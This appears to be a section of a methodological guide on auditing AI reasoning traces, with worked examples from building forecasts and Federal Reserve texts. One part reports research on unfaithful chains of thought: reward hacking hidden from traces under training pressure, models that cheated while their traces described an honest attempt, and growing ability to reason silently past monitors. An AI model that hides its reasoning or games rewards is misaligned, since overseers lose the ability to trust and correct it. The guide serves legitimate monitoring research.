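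Before reading any traces, the auditor should also set aside some projects at random, with all five traces from each, and leave them unread until the final test. Holding back individual traces would not work. If one project has a flooded site and all five of its traces fail, an auditor who reads four of them might conclude that the word "flood" predicts failure. The fifth would seem to confirm this, although all the evidence comes from one project.

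Closely related cases should stay on the same side of the split for the same reason. Abdollahi and colleagues ran each program on 12 inputs, and Claude's 178 failures on the unusual but valid inputs of the harder benchmark came from only 126 programs, so anyone testing a pattern on those data should hold back whole programs. Koussios and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only one question about each net. In the building example, two phases of the same school should stay together.

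How many projects to hold back depends on the rarest consideration the auditor hopes to test. If the auditor sets aside one project in five, the final test would include about 100 of the 500 projects with a pending permit. For a risk that arises in only 50 projects, it would include about ten, too few to confirm anything but a very large effect.

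## Checking how much the written reasoning reveals

The planning office now has 10,000 traces and knows which ended in a wrong answer. Before it counts what the traces leave out, it has to address the main objection to the method, which is that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. The model could take a pending permit into account without mentioning it, or write a careful paragraph about the permit that has no effect on its answer.

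*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer. For a single consideration, there are four possibilities.

| | The permit affects the answer | The permit does not affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions the permit | Accurate report | Discussion without effect |
| The trace leaves the permit out | Hidden influence | Real neglect |

Counting mentions separates the two rows but not the two columns, so hidden influence and real neglect look the same.

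### Predicting a failure and explaining it

How much the written reasoning needs to reveal depends on what the office wants to do with it. If the office only wants to know which answers a planner should check by hand, it just needs a correlation that still holds next month. For example, if answers are wrong more often when the trace leaves out permits, the office can send those cases to a planner without knowing why. Much of the work on the Greenbook makes this kind of claim, which holds whether the staff chose gloomy words out of private worry or habit.

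The claim that the model *overlooked* the permit is about what caused the answer, so it requires faithful written reasoning as well as a correlation. It also leads to a different remedy, such as reminding the model about permits. But if the model already allows for permits without writing it down, the reminder could do nothing or make the model count the same delay twice.

Most research on the question concerns prediction, usually under the term *monitorability*. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's traces outperform monitors that see only its actions. This is good evidence that traces carry information, but a monitor can succeed even if many traces are incomplete,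 because it only needs enough of them to contain a clue.

### Evidence that traces leave things out

In an early demonstration, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the design is still useful because a changed answer shows that the hint had an effect, even if the hint doesn't appear in the trace.

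The counting study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, instead tested whether the visible work could have produced the answer. The models had to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a". In 434 wrong traces, the answer did not follow from the text. Some of these traces described a method but did no arithmetic, some broke off, and some contradicted their own answer. Others named a number before any counting began and then "confirmed" it.

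Correct answers, too, sometimes did not follow from the written reasoning. Each model usually miscounted lists beyond a certain length. The researchers read the traces for 80 correct answers on lists longer than that, and 30 contained no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

Counting identical items is an unusual task, though. A note made halfway through can't be tied to a place in the list, so writing helps less than it would in other tasks. Some providers also supplied summaries instead of the raw reasoning. An auditor of building forecasts should therefore check what share of wrong traces fail to support their answers. It could be large, but it may not be 62%.

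Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

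General progress seems to be part of the cause. Wang, Low and colleagues studied OpenAI's models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and found that silent reasoning improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of ordinary text, and developers try to lower it because that makes models more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If the relation holds, a method that works on this year's model may work less well on its successor, even if nobody has tried to make the traces less revealing.

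### How training changes what traces show

Training can also change the text more directly. A model sometimes learns to collect its training reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, it might write code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. If a developer penalises the model whenever its trace discusses such a shortcut, the model may only learn to stop discussing it.

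Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a case like this, in which the training pressure reached the written reasoning. It was a small training run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

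An auditor who tracked only mentions of hacking in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a similar run from the same report, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run. This comparison rests on one pair of small runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

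Training pressure can make traces misleading even when it isn't aimed at the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained open models on tasks they could cheat at. In some runs, the researchers added a *KL penalty*, which is commonly used to keep a model's outputs close to those of an earlier version. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while their traces described an honest attempt at the problem. A plausible reason is that the earlier version would also have described an honest attempt, so this text drew little penalty, while open talk of cheating would have drawn more.

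Researchers have also tested whether a model can control its traces when told to, for instance by leaving out a certain subject. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and worse when they reasoned for longer. But the ability is easy to teach. A month later METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that training on only 240 examples made models noticeably better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can also increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

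These tests measure what a model can do when asked. Nobody has told the planning office's model to hide permits, and it has no obvious reason to. The more ordinary worry is still that training favoured brevity, so the model stopped mentioning permits in its reasoning even though they still affect its answer.

### What the committee did once it knew it was on the record

People also write and speak differently when someone will judge their words, and the Federal Reserve is an unusually clear case. From the 1970s it taped the meetings of its policy committee to help prepare the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Alan Greenspan discovered and revealed that the staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts,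 and soon agreed to publish all future ones too.

Researchers therefore have the same committee's words from before and after members learned that their discussions were not private. Greenspan had told Congress he feared that publication would lead to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used the episode to test two predictions from economic theory, both of which assume that members care about their reputation for expertise. The *discipline effect* is that people prepare more thoroughly when outsiders will be able to judge them. The *conformity effect* is that people who are unsure of their own expertise stay close to the group's view to avoid being the only one who was wrong.

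The researchers measured how much each member said at each meeting and used a topic model to estimate what fraction was about each subject. They did this separately for the two main parts of a meeting. Members first discuss the economy, largely from prepared statements, and then discuss policy, where they improvise more.

Hansen and colleagues compared the same members before and after 1993 and found that meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. But the economy also changed in those years, which changed what the committee had to discuss. So the researchers also compared the changes among members with less and more experience of monetary policy. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy affects all members. The effect of publication is then the extra change among newcomers, a design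 economists call difference-in-differences.

Both effects appeared, but in different parts of the meeting. When discussing the economy, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues, as the discipline effect predicts. When discussing policy, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which fits the conformity effect.

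To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members later discussed. After 1993 the newcomers gained influence, particularly over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as important as the conformity effect. That conclusion is less secure than the rest of the study, because colleagues might take up a subject that a newcomer had prepared well even if the newcomer was wrong about the economy. The design also can't detect any change that newcomers and veterans shared equally.

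The same change widened the range of topics in one half of the meeting and narrowed it in the other. An auditor therefore could not have recovered what the members would have said in private by applying a single correction, such as assuming that people under observation always say less. The transcripts from before the financial crisis all date from after the change, so conformity may explain some of the missing disagreement about housing. If it does, members had more doubts than they voiced.

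Hansen and colleagues could isolate the effect of pressure because they had a comparison group, the veterans, that faced less of it. Google could do the same because the second training run also faced less pressure. An auditor who has traces from only one finished model has no such comparison group.

### When a model has to write things down

Traces can still be informative despite this evidence, because a model can leave out its reasoning only if it can do without writing it. When a problem has too many steps for that, the model must write down intermediate results and use them, so the text becomes part of how it reaches the answer. METR made a similar argument in August 2025, after repeating the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The traces then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found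 that longer traces usually reveal more.

The counting study tested the idea directly by also having its models track four objects through a series of swaps. Written reasoning helps with this task because each swap is a separate line that the model can name and find again. With written reasoning switched on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. The median gain in counting was close to zero.

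While one open-weight model processed the last swap, the researchers also replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different series of swaps. When the model had to answer at once, it moved toward the answer for the wrong series in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the set-up, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham replacement. When it could reason in writing first, it reread the swaps and undid the interference in 38 of 39 cases. This shows that the answer came from the written work in that setting, but the test covered only one model and an artificial task.

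The reply supports conclusions about long chains of reasoning, such as a construction schedule with thirty dependent stages, but it gives much less support to conclusions about whether a model considered a single fact. A model could easily read that a permit is pending and become a little less confident without writing anything down, because this takes no long calculation. Many of the considerations an auditor will want to count are this simple, so a missing mention is weak evidence of neglect in the cases that are easiest to count. A problem that last year's model had to work through in writing may also not require writing from this year's.

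The invented example has both kinds of reasoning. The model will probably need to write down some of its work to figure out whether a permit arriving in May would push the concrete work into winter, and how that would affect the opening date. A trace that lays out a long schedule without mentioning the permit is therefore better evidence that the model failed to consider it than a three-line trace that says the contractor is reliable.

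### Checks to run before the audit

The office can run a few checks to learn how far to trust its traces. It should run them on projects outside the set it holds back for the final test.

The check that takes the least work is whether a reader can derive the answer from the text. The office removes the final answer and any sentence that states it from 100 random traces, then asks a labeller what the model concluded and how confident it was. The office needs the confidence because there are only two possible answers. If the model's answer is "on time" in 80% of cases, a labeller who always guesses "on time" will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. The labeller should also mark where the model first commits to an answer because, as the counting traces show, when the answer comes before the working, the rest of the text may only justify it.

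The second check is to cut the written reasoning short. The office stops the model at the start, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a trace, and makes it answer immediately. This is practical with an open-weight model but usually impossible with a closed one. In the invented example, the model is right 70% of the time with full traces. If it were still right 69% of the time with no written reasoning, the text would contribute little to its accuracy, and gaps in the text would be poor evidence of gaps in its judgement. A fall to 55% would suggest that the writing matters. The office should also count how often individual answers change, because the model can get different projects wrong while its overall accuracy stays the same. Interrupting a model can itself disturb its answers, so the office should stop some traces just before the end to measure that effect.

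Even a large fall would show only that the writing as a whole matters. To find out about permits, the office can borrow the logic of the experiments with hints and change the fact itself. It takes files in which a permit is pending, makes copies in which the city has already granted it, and runs both versions several times. Suppose the traces mention the permit in neither version. If the share of "on time" answers rises from 60% to 80% when the permit is granted, the model has been using the permit silently, and calling it a blind spot would be wrong. If the share barely moves, the silence probably does reflect neglect. The copies need care, since a file that says "permit granted" on one page and "awaiting permit" on another tests something else. (A reminder test, which comes later in an audit, leaves the facts alone and points the model to them.)

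The last check is whether training rewarded or penalised anything about the traces, such as their length, tone or subject matter. This is the hardest check to complete because the auditor depends on the developer for the answer. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't have to publish how it trained them, and in Google's case the pressure appeared in a run that was never part of a product. Where the developer has documented the training, the auditor should look for any point at which the scoring process could see the reasoning, even indirectly, such as through a limit on total length.

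If the office doesn't know how the model was trained and the other checks give mixed results, it should not yet report that the model overlooks permits. If answers whose traces don't mention permits turn out to be wrong more often, the office can still report that and send those cases to a planner.

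## Measuring tone and expressed doubt

Tone is the easiest property of a trace to measure, since a short program can score all 10,000 of the planning office's traces within minutes. In a reasoning trace, the interesting part of tone is usually how much doubt the text expresses, rather than how gloomy or cheerful it sounds, as in an economic forecast. Doubt shows up in *hedging words* such as "might" and "probably", and in blunter words such as "guess" and "stuck". An auditor wants to know whether these words appear more often in traces with wrong answers and, if so, what can be learned from them.

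### Building a word-list score

The auditor starts by choosing a list of words. Sharpe and colleagues, who linked the tone of the Greenbook to forecast errors, began with the Harvard IV psychosocial dictionary, a general list of English words with good or bad connotations. They kept the words that occurred in their documents, then removed those with a special meaning in economics. For example, "fed" is negative in the Harvard list because people say they are "fed up", so every mention of the Fed would have made the text look gloomier. They removed "interest" and "hedge" for similar reasons. This left 231 positive words, such as "buoyant" and "favorable", and 102 negative ones, such as "sluggish" and "fragile".

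The same list would work badly on building files. It counts "support" and "sound" as positive, but in a trace about a school they may refer to a steel beam and noise insulation. Hedging words can also be miscounted. If the software ignores capital letters, it will count the month in "the permit should arrive in May" as the hedge "may".

Matching rules can prevent some of these mistakes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe", and skips a word if a negation such as "not" or "never" comes just before it. Handling negation may matter less than expected. When Sharpe and colleagues ignored words that followed a negation, the new scores had a 98% correlation with the old ones.

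Deciding what counts as doubt is harder. The moral judgement study uses a list of twelve hedges, including "perhaps", "could" and "unclear". For reasoning traces, *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a much broader definition that includes "roughly", "typically" and "in some cases". Under that definition, "permits typically take six weeks" raises the doubt score, although it reports a fact and expresses no doubt about the answer.

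Next, the program counts the words and weights them. The usual scheme is *tf-idf*, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives more weight to words that few documents contain. In its basic form, a word's weight is its share of the words in the trace, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total number of traces divided by the number that contain the word. Here is the calculation for two words in an invented 400-word trace:

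| | "stuck" | "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the trace | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the trace's words | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Share of all traces containing the word | 10% | 80% |
| Rarity factor | ln 10 = 2.30 | ln 1.25 = 0.22 |
| Weight | 0.0115 | 0.0022 |

"Stuck" gets about five times the weight of "likely" despite occurring half as often. Most traces contain "likely", so its presence does little to distinguish this one. A word that occurs in every trace gets no weight because the logarithm of 1 is zero, though some software adds a constant to avoid this.

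The trace's score is the sum of the weights of all its doubt words, which is 0.0137 if these two are the only ones. To measure tone using both positive and negative words, the program subtracts the negative total from the positive one. Neither score means much by itself, so the program finally *standardises* it by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the average trace scores 0.0057 and the standard deviation is 0.0040, this trace is two standard deviations more doubtful than average.

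Standardised scores only compare a text with others in the same corpus. If the office standardises two models' scores separately, each model will average zero, even if one hedges in every second sentence and the other never hedges. The office should therefore not conclude from these scores that the two models are equally doubtful.

Sharpe and colleagues also had to deal with noise. The score often jumped and fell back when the author changed or a passage discussed revisions since the previous forecast, so they used a statistical model to separate these jumps from a slow-moving trend. Traces aren't ordered in time as forecasts are, but the office can average the scores of the five traces it has for each project, which removes some of the chance variation in wording. That average describes the whole project, so it can't explain why one trace fails and another succeeds.

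### What tone added to the Federal Reserve's forecasts

In the Greenbooks from 1970 to 2009, Sharpe and colleagues' smoothed score explained 12% of the variance in the forecast errors for growth over the next four quarters, and 14% for unemployment. The unsmoothed score explained only 4% for growth. Even 12% is notable, because the errors in ideal forecasts could not be predicted from the text.

Gloomier texts preceded larger inflation errors, but these were as likely to be overestimates as underestimates, so tone did not predict the average error.

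For growth and unemployment, gloomy words mostly signalled a greater risk of a bad surprise, and cheerful words were not a sign of a good one. The researchers used *quantile regression*, which estimates how the low and high ends of a range of outcomes move, whereas ordinary regression estimates only the average. As the text became gloomier, the 10th percentile of growth errors fell about twice as steeply as the average error, while the 90th percentile did not move detectably.

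Tone was also most useful when the staff's numerical forecasts were least reliable. In the quarter of the sample with the highest economic uncertainty, the staff's forecast explained 20% of the variation in growth. Adding smoothed tone raised this to 58%. When the staff forecast growth below 2.5%, the forecast alone explained almost none of the variation, while the forecast and tone together explained 31%. The encompassing test, a later step of the audit, uses the same kind of comparison.

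The 58% figure warrants some caution because a quarter of the sample is only about 90 documents, probably from a few turbulent periods. Each outcome also covers a year, so the outcomes for neighbouring documents mostly overlap. The general finding is better supported, because Greenbook tone also predicted the errors of private forecasters, who had no part in writing it.

The tone of the Greenbook had a correlation of 0.51 with the tone of the minutes of the meeting that followed, but only 0.04 with the tone of the short statement the committee issued. The statement had lost the signal almost completely, which is another reason not to rely on the summaries that AI companies supply in place of full traces.

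More worryingly, Sharpe and colleagues found little agreement when they scored the same Greenbooks with a rival word list, which the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald had built for company reports. The two scores had a correlation of just 16%, and they moved in opposite directions over much of the 1990s. Either list was a reasonable choice for measuring tone, so an analyst who had started with the other one could have reached different conclusions. An auditor who tries ten lists and reports the one that best predicts failure will almost certainly overstate how well it works. It is safer to choose the list before looking at the failures, or to choose it using some projects and test it on others.

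### Words of doubt in reasoning traces

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, looked for such words in the traces of two models that are now old, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. The models correctly answered about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields.

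The team began with a list of hedges from earlier research on human writing and measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained one. More hedging went with lower accuracy, but the link was weak. The correlations were −0.24 and −0.14 on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on the harder test. The −0.04 was too small to distinguish from chance.

For every common word, the team then compared the accuracy of traces that contained it with the model's average. Traces containing "complexity", "guess", "stuck" or "hard" did worst. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's traces containing "guess" were right only 42% as often as its average trace. No word predicted success as reliably. Only "so" was consistently associated with higher accuracy, which the researchers attributed to chance.

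To test how well words predict errors, they trained a small neural network using the 25 words with the worst records. They reported its performance as a *Matthews correlation*, which is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose the planning office flags every trace that contains certain words, with this invented result:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
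| Not flagged | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The rule is correct for 7,000 of the 10,000 traces, or 70%. But the office could get 70% by flagging nothing, since 70% of the answers are right, so plain accuracy makes the rule look worthless. In fact, half of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with a quarter of the others. The Matthews correlation captures this. It multiplies the two correct cells together, subtracts the product of the two incorrect cells, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

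(1,000 × 6,000 − 1,000 × 2,000) ÷ √(2,000 × 8,000 × 3,000 × 7,000) = 0.22

A perfect rule would score 1, a useless one 0, and one that is always wrong −1.

The network scored 0.229 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.354 on Omni-MATH. A rule based on the models' stated confidence scored only 0.085 and 0.065. Marking an answer as wrong if its trace contained any of the five worst words did nearly as well as the network, scoring 0.215 and 0.305. Trace length was much less useful. Longer traces were less accurate on Omni-MATH, but length had no visible relation to accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder test.

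These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team appears to have picked the words using all the traces, including those it later used for testing. The network's inputs are also unclear. The paper lists only the 25 words in one place but adds length, emotion and hedging in another.

Besides "guess" and "stuck", the 25 words include "four", "positions" and "combination", which have nothing to do with uncertainty. They sound like words from counting problems, and discrete mathematics was the weakest area of Omni-MATH for both models, so the network may have partly learned to recognise a difficult kind of problem. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that even words that do express doubt might be more common on hard problems. The office can check this by comparing traces from the same project to see whether the failed ones contain more doubt than the successful ones.

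### Where wording predicts little

More recent studies suggest that how well a trace's wording predicts a right answer depends heavily on the subject. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. It used surface features of each trace, such as length, hedging, words of revision like "wait", and the share of digits, to predict whether the answer was right. The measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

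| Subject | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.820 | 0.665 | 0.694 |
| Medicine | 0.588 | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| Elementary science | 0.610 | 0.495 | 0.560 |

Wording was a fair guide to errors in mathematics and nearly useless elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues suggest that answers in medicine and science depend more on factual knowledge. A calculation error often produces a sign the model can detect, such as an equation that doesn't balance, whereas a model can repeat a false claim about a drug in smooth prose. Predicting whether a building will open on time seems closer to the medical case, so the planning office should not expect the Omni-MATH results to carry over.

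The signal also changed with training. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 only to get mathematics answers right, the AUROC fell from 0.665 to 0.592. When they also rewarded reasoning that supported the answer and confidence that matched that support, it was 0.741. An auditor should recheck a word list whenever the developer updates the model, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, a study of classroom transcripts by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, reports a much stronger result. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's idea, and gave a short reason for each of the 30,300 labels. The team turned the reasons into tf-idf weights and trained a classifier to predict which labels matched those of human experts. The classifier was right 81% of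 the time and had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of cases it found. The published figures imply that always giving the more common answer would have had an F1 score of about 0.70, so the gain is smaller than 0.83 alone suggests.

Hedging was more common in the reasons for wrong labels, and causal words such as "because" were more common in the reasons for correct ones. But much of the classifier's success probably came from words that describe the evidence for a label rather than words that express doubt. For the label "restating", "verbatim" was a sign that the label was correct and "clarify" that it was wrong, because a teacher who clarifies an idea is doing more than repeating it. The texts were also brief justifications that the models wrote on request, so they are a poor substitute for reasoning traces.

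One of the study's examples shows how a word count can mislead. A model wrote that a teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty about its label. The word seems more likely to be part of the teacher's point about the object, which the model was reporting.

The absence of doubt can be more informative than its presence. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) studied seven models on science and general reasoning questions. They built a separate list of hedging words for each model from 90 of its traces, because models hedge in different ways. The quarter of traces with no hedges led to the right answer 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. Many of the traces without hedges were probably short ones on easy questions, which leave little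 room for a hedge. The result is still useful for identifying answers that need no second look, but it is little evidence of how informative the words themselves are.

For the full range of traces, Pandey and colleagues divided the number of hedges by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify", on the theory that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.751, hardly better than the 0.745 for the models' stated confidence, though combining the two gave 0.790. The result did not reproduce the large advantage of words over stated confidence that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found in 2025. The method also failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the team had only compressed summaries. Only 7 of its 775 texts counted as free of hedges, and 4 of those led to a right answer.

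### Model raters and readings from inside the model

Counting words from a list can't show whether a model is expressing its own doubt or describing someone else's. A person, or another AI model that reads the whole passage, can tell the difference. Unlike a word list, a model rater can also follow an instruction such as "mark only doubt about whether the project will finish on time".

Raters also make mistakes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used them to judge whether a trace admits that a hint influenced its answer. The researchers preferred raters to word matching because a trace can repeat a hint only to reject it. Their first rater, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with human readers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked contained an admission, and it missed about two thirds of the traces that did contain one. GPT-4o did better, with 87% agreement and 80%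 of its marks correct. The office should therefore check a rater's overall agreement with people, how many of its marks are right, and how many cases it misses.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had o3-mini score the emotional tone of each trace, but these scores predicted accuracy less well than the words in the trace did. Claude's traces tended to become more positive in tone and DeepSeek-R1's slightly more negative, which may reflect how each company trained its model.

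Even human readers disagree about how much doubt a text expresses unless the definition is precise. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted answers by how much uncertainty they expressed. Their agreement was at first only 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Those definitions put "likely" in the same class as a plain statement, but it is one of the 25 words that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues linked to errors.

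The planning office could sensibly run the word list on every trace and use a model rater on a few hundred random passages that contain the listed words. If the ratings show that "may" usually refers to the month, the office can correct the list.

All these methods rely on the text, which can express doubt that no longer affects the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace where the model settled on its answer. Words such as "wait" and "but" at the start of sentences were among the most common markers both before and after that point. A "wait" near the end may therefore be a habit of style.

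With an open-weight model, the office could also look for uncertainty in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and recorded a model's activations as it read them. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents the concept. The study then measured how far Qwen3-8B's activations pointed in the uncertainty direction as it worked through 698 science and mathematics questions. Correct and incorrect traces started at similar levels of uncertainty, but near the end the correct ones shifted sharply towards confidence while the incorrect ones stayed uncertain.

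This is a promising addition, but it isn't an independent check on the words, because a model that has just written "I'm stuck" also processes that phrase, and the reading may partly reflect it. The researchers warn that a related concept can also produce a strong reading. They compared averages, so the result does not show how well the method would identify individual wrong answers.

### Doubt about the wrong thing

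Sadi and colleagues' main experiment comes close to testing whether tone can reveal a blind spot. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each both complete and with a crucial detail removed. One incomplete question was "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the chief's name removed. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

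The wording of the answers gave almost no sign of which ones were guesses. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both versions, three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The study used final answers from models with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, and full traces might have shown more doubt. But the result makes sense, because a model that hasn't detected missing information is unlikely to express doubt about it.

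The same could happen with permits. Suppose one of the office's traces contains a long passage of worry about frozen ground but nothing about the pending permit. A doubt score would flag it, but a planner who followed up on the doubt would check the weather forecast instead of the permit. Another trace might sound confident because it leaves out the permit. The score would not flag it, although it is the better example of a blind spot.

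The office can still use the score to decide which answers a planner should read first. In the invented table above, reading the 2,000 flagged traces would uncover 1,000 wrong answers, twice as many as expected from reading 2,000 unflagged ones. But 2,000 wrong answers would remain among the unflagged traces, and the planner couldn't tell from the score what was overlooked in any of them. To find that out, the office has to measure what the traces are about, which would also let it measure the tone of the passages on a single topic.

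## Measuring how much attention each topic gets

If the planning office searched its traces for the word "permit", it would miss the phrase "the city has not signed off on the plans". A word search also cannot find subjects that nobody thought to search for. Economists therefore often use topic models, which identify subjects from the texts themselves.

### How a topic model works

The usual choice is *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), which Hansen and colleagues applied to the Federal Reserve's transcripts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the corpus. The method starts from an imaginary account of how the texts came about:

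1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word.
2. For each text, draw the share that belongs to each topic.
3. For each word in the text, pick a topic at random according to the text's shares, then pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

The draws in the first two steps come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. To get the probability of a word in a text, multiply each topic's share of the text by the word's probability in that topic, then add up the results:

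p(word) = θ₁ × β₁(word) + θ₂ × β₂(word) + …

Here θ₁ is the first topic's share of the text and β₁(word) is the word's probability in that topic. In this invented case there are only two topics and five words, and the trace is 25% about permits and 75% about the weather. (A real model would give very small probabilities in place of the zeros.)

| Word | Permit topic | Weather topic | This trace |
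|---|---|---|---|
| permit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| office | 0.30 | 0 | 0.075 |
| delay | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| frost | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| concrete | 0 | 0.40 | 0.300 |

For "delay", the sum is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125. The permit topic contributes 0.05 of this, so there is a 40% chance that a "delay" in this trace comes from the permit topic. If the trace were 75% about permits, the chance would be 86%. A word list can't make this adjustment, because it assigns "delay" to the same subject wherever it occurs.

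Although people don't write by drawing words at random, and LDA ignores word order, this imaginary account lets software work backwards from real texts to the topics and shares that would make those texts most probable. The estimated values of θ are the topic shares an auditor wants. Researchers usually remove very common words such as "the" before running LDA, so the shares refer to the words that remain.

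### Choosing the number of topics and naming them

Researchers who use LDA have to choose the number of topics themselves. Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall (2026), in *Embracing the Future*, had to make this choice for 43,152 sentences from the Federal Reserve's minutes of 1997 to 2023. They used a structural topic model, an extension of LDA in which the expected topic shares can depend on facts about each text, such as the unemployment rate at the time.

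The researchers tried models with between 2 and 60 topics and scored each model in two ways. *Coherence* measures how often a topic's likeliest words occur together, and tends to be higher with a few broad topics. *Exclusivity* measures whether the frequent words in one topic are rare in the others, and tends to be higher with many narrow topics. They chose 12 topics because they cared about broad subjects and had only about 210 releases of minutes to relate the topics to. An auditor looking for one neglected consideration would usually need more topics, since broad ones can hide it.

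The software returns a list of words for each topic, and a person has to name the topic. Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall did this by reading each topic's most typical words and sentences. Their chart of likely words for the topic they called "uncertainty" includes "productivity", "costs" and "quarters" but not the word "uncertainty", which appears under "financial stability" instead. A reader who saw only the names could easily misunderstand a graph of either topic, so auditors should publish the most likely words and a few typical passages along with each name.

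### Grouping texts by meaning

Newer methods start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. "The permit is pending" and "the city has not signed off" share almost no words but should have similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm such as *k-means* then sorts the texts into a chosen number of groups, putting each text in the group whose centre is nearest to its embedding.

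Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) measures how often each topic comes up in conversations with the company's Claude models. Claude first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then computes embeddings of one attribute and groups them with k-means. Claude names and describes each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy. In a sample of one million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations.

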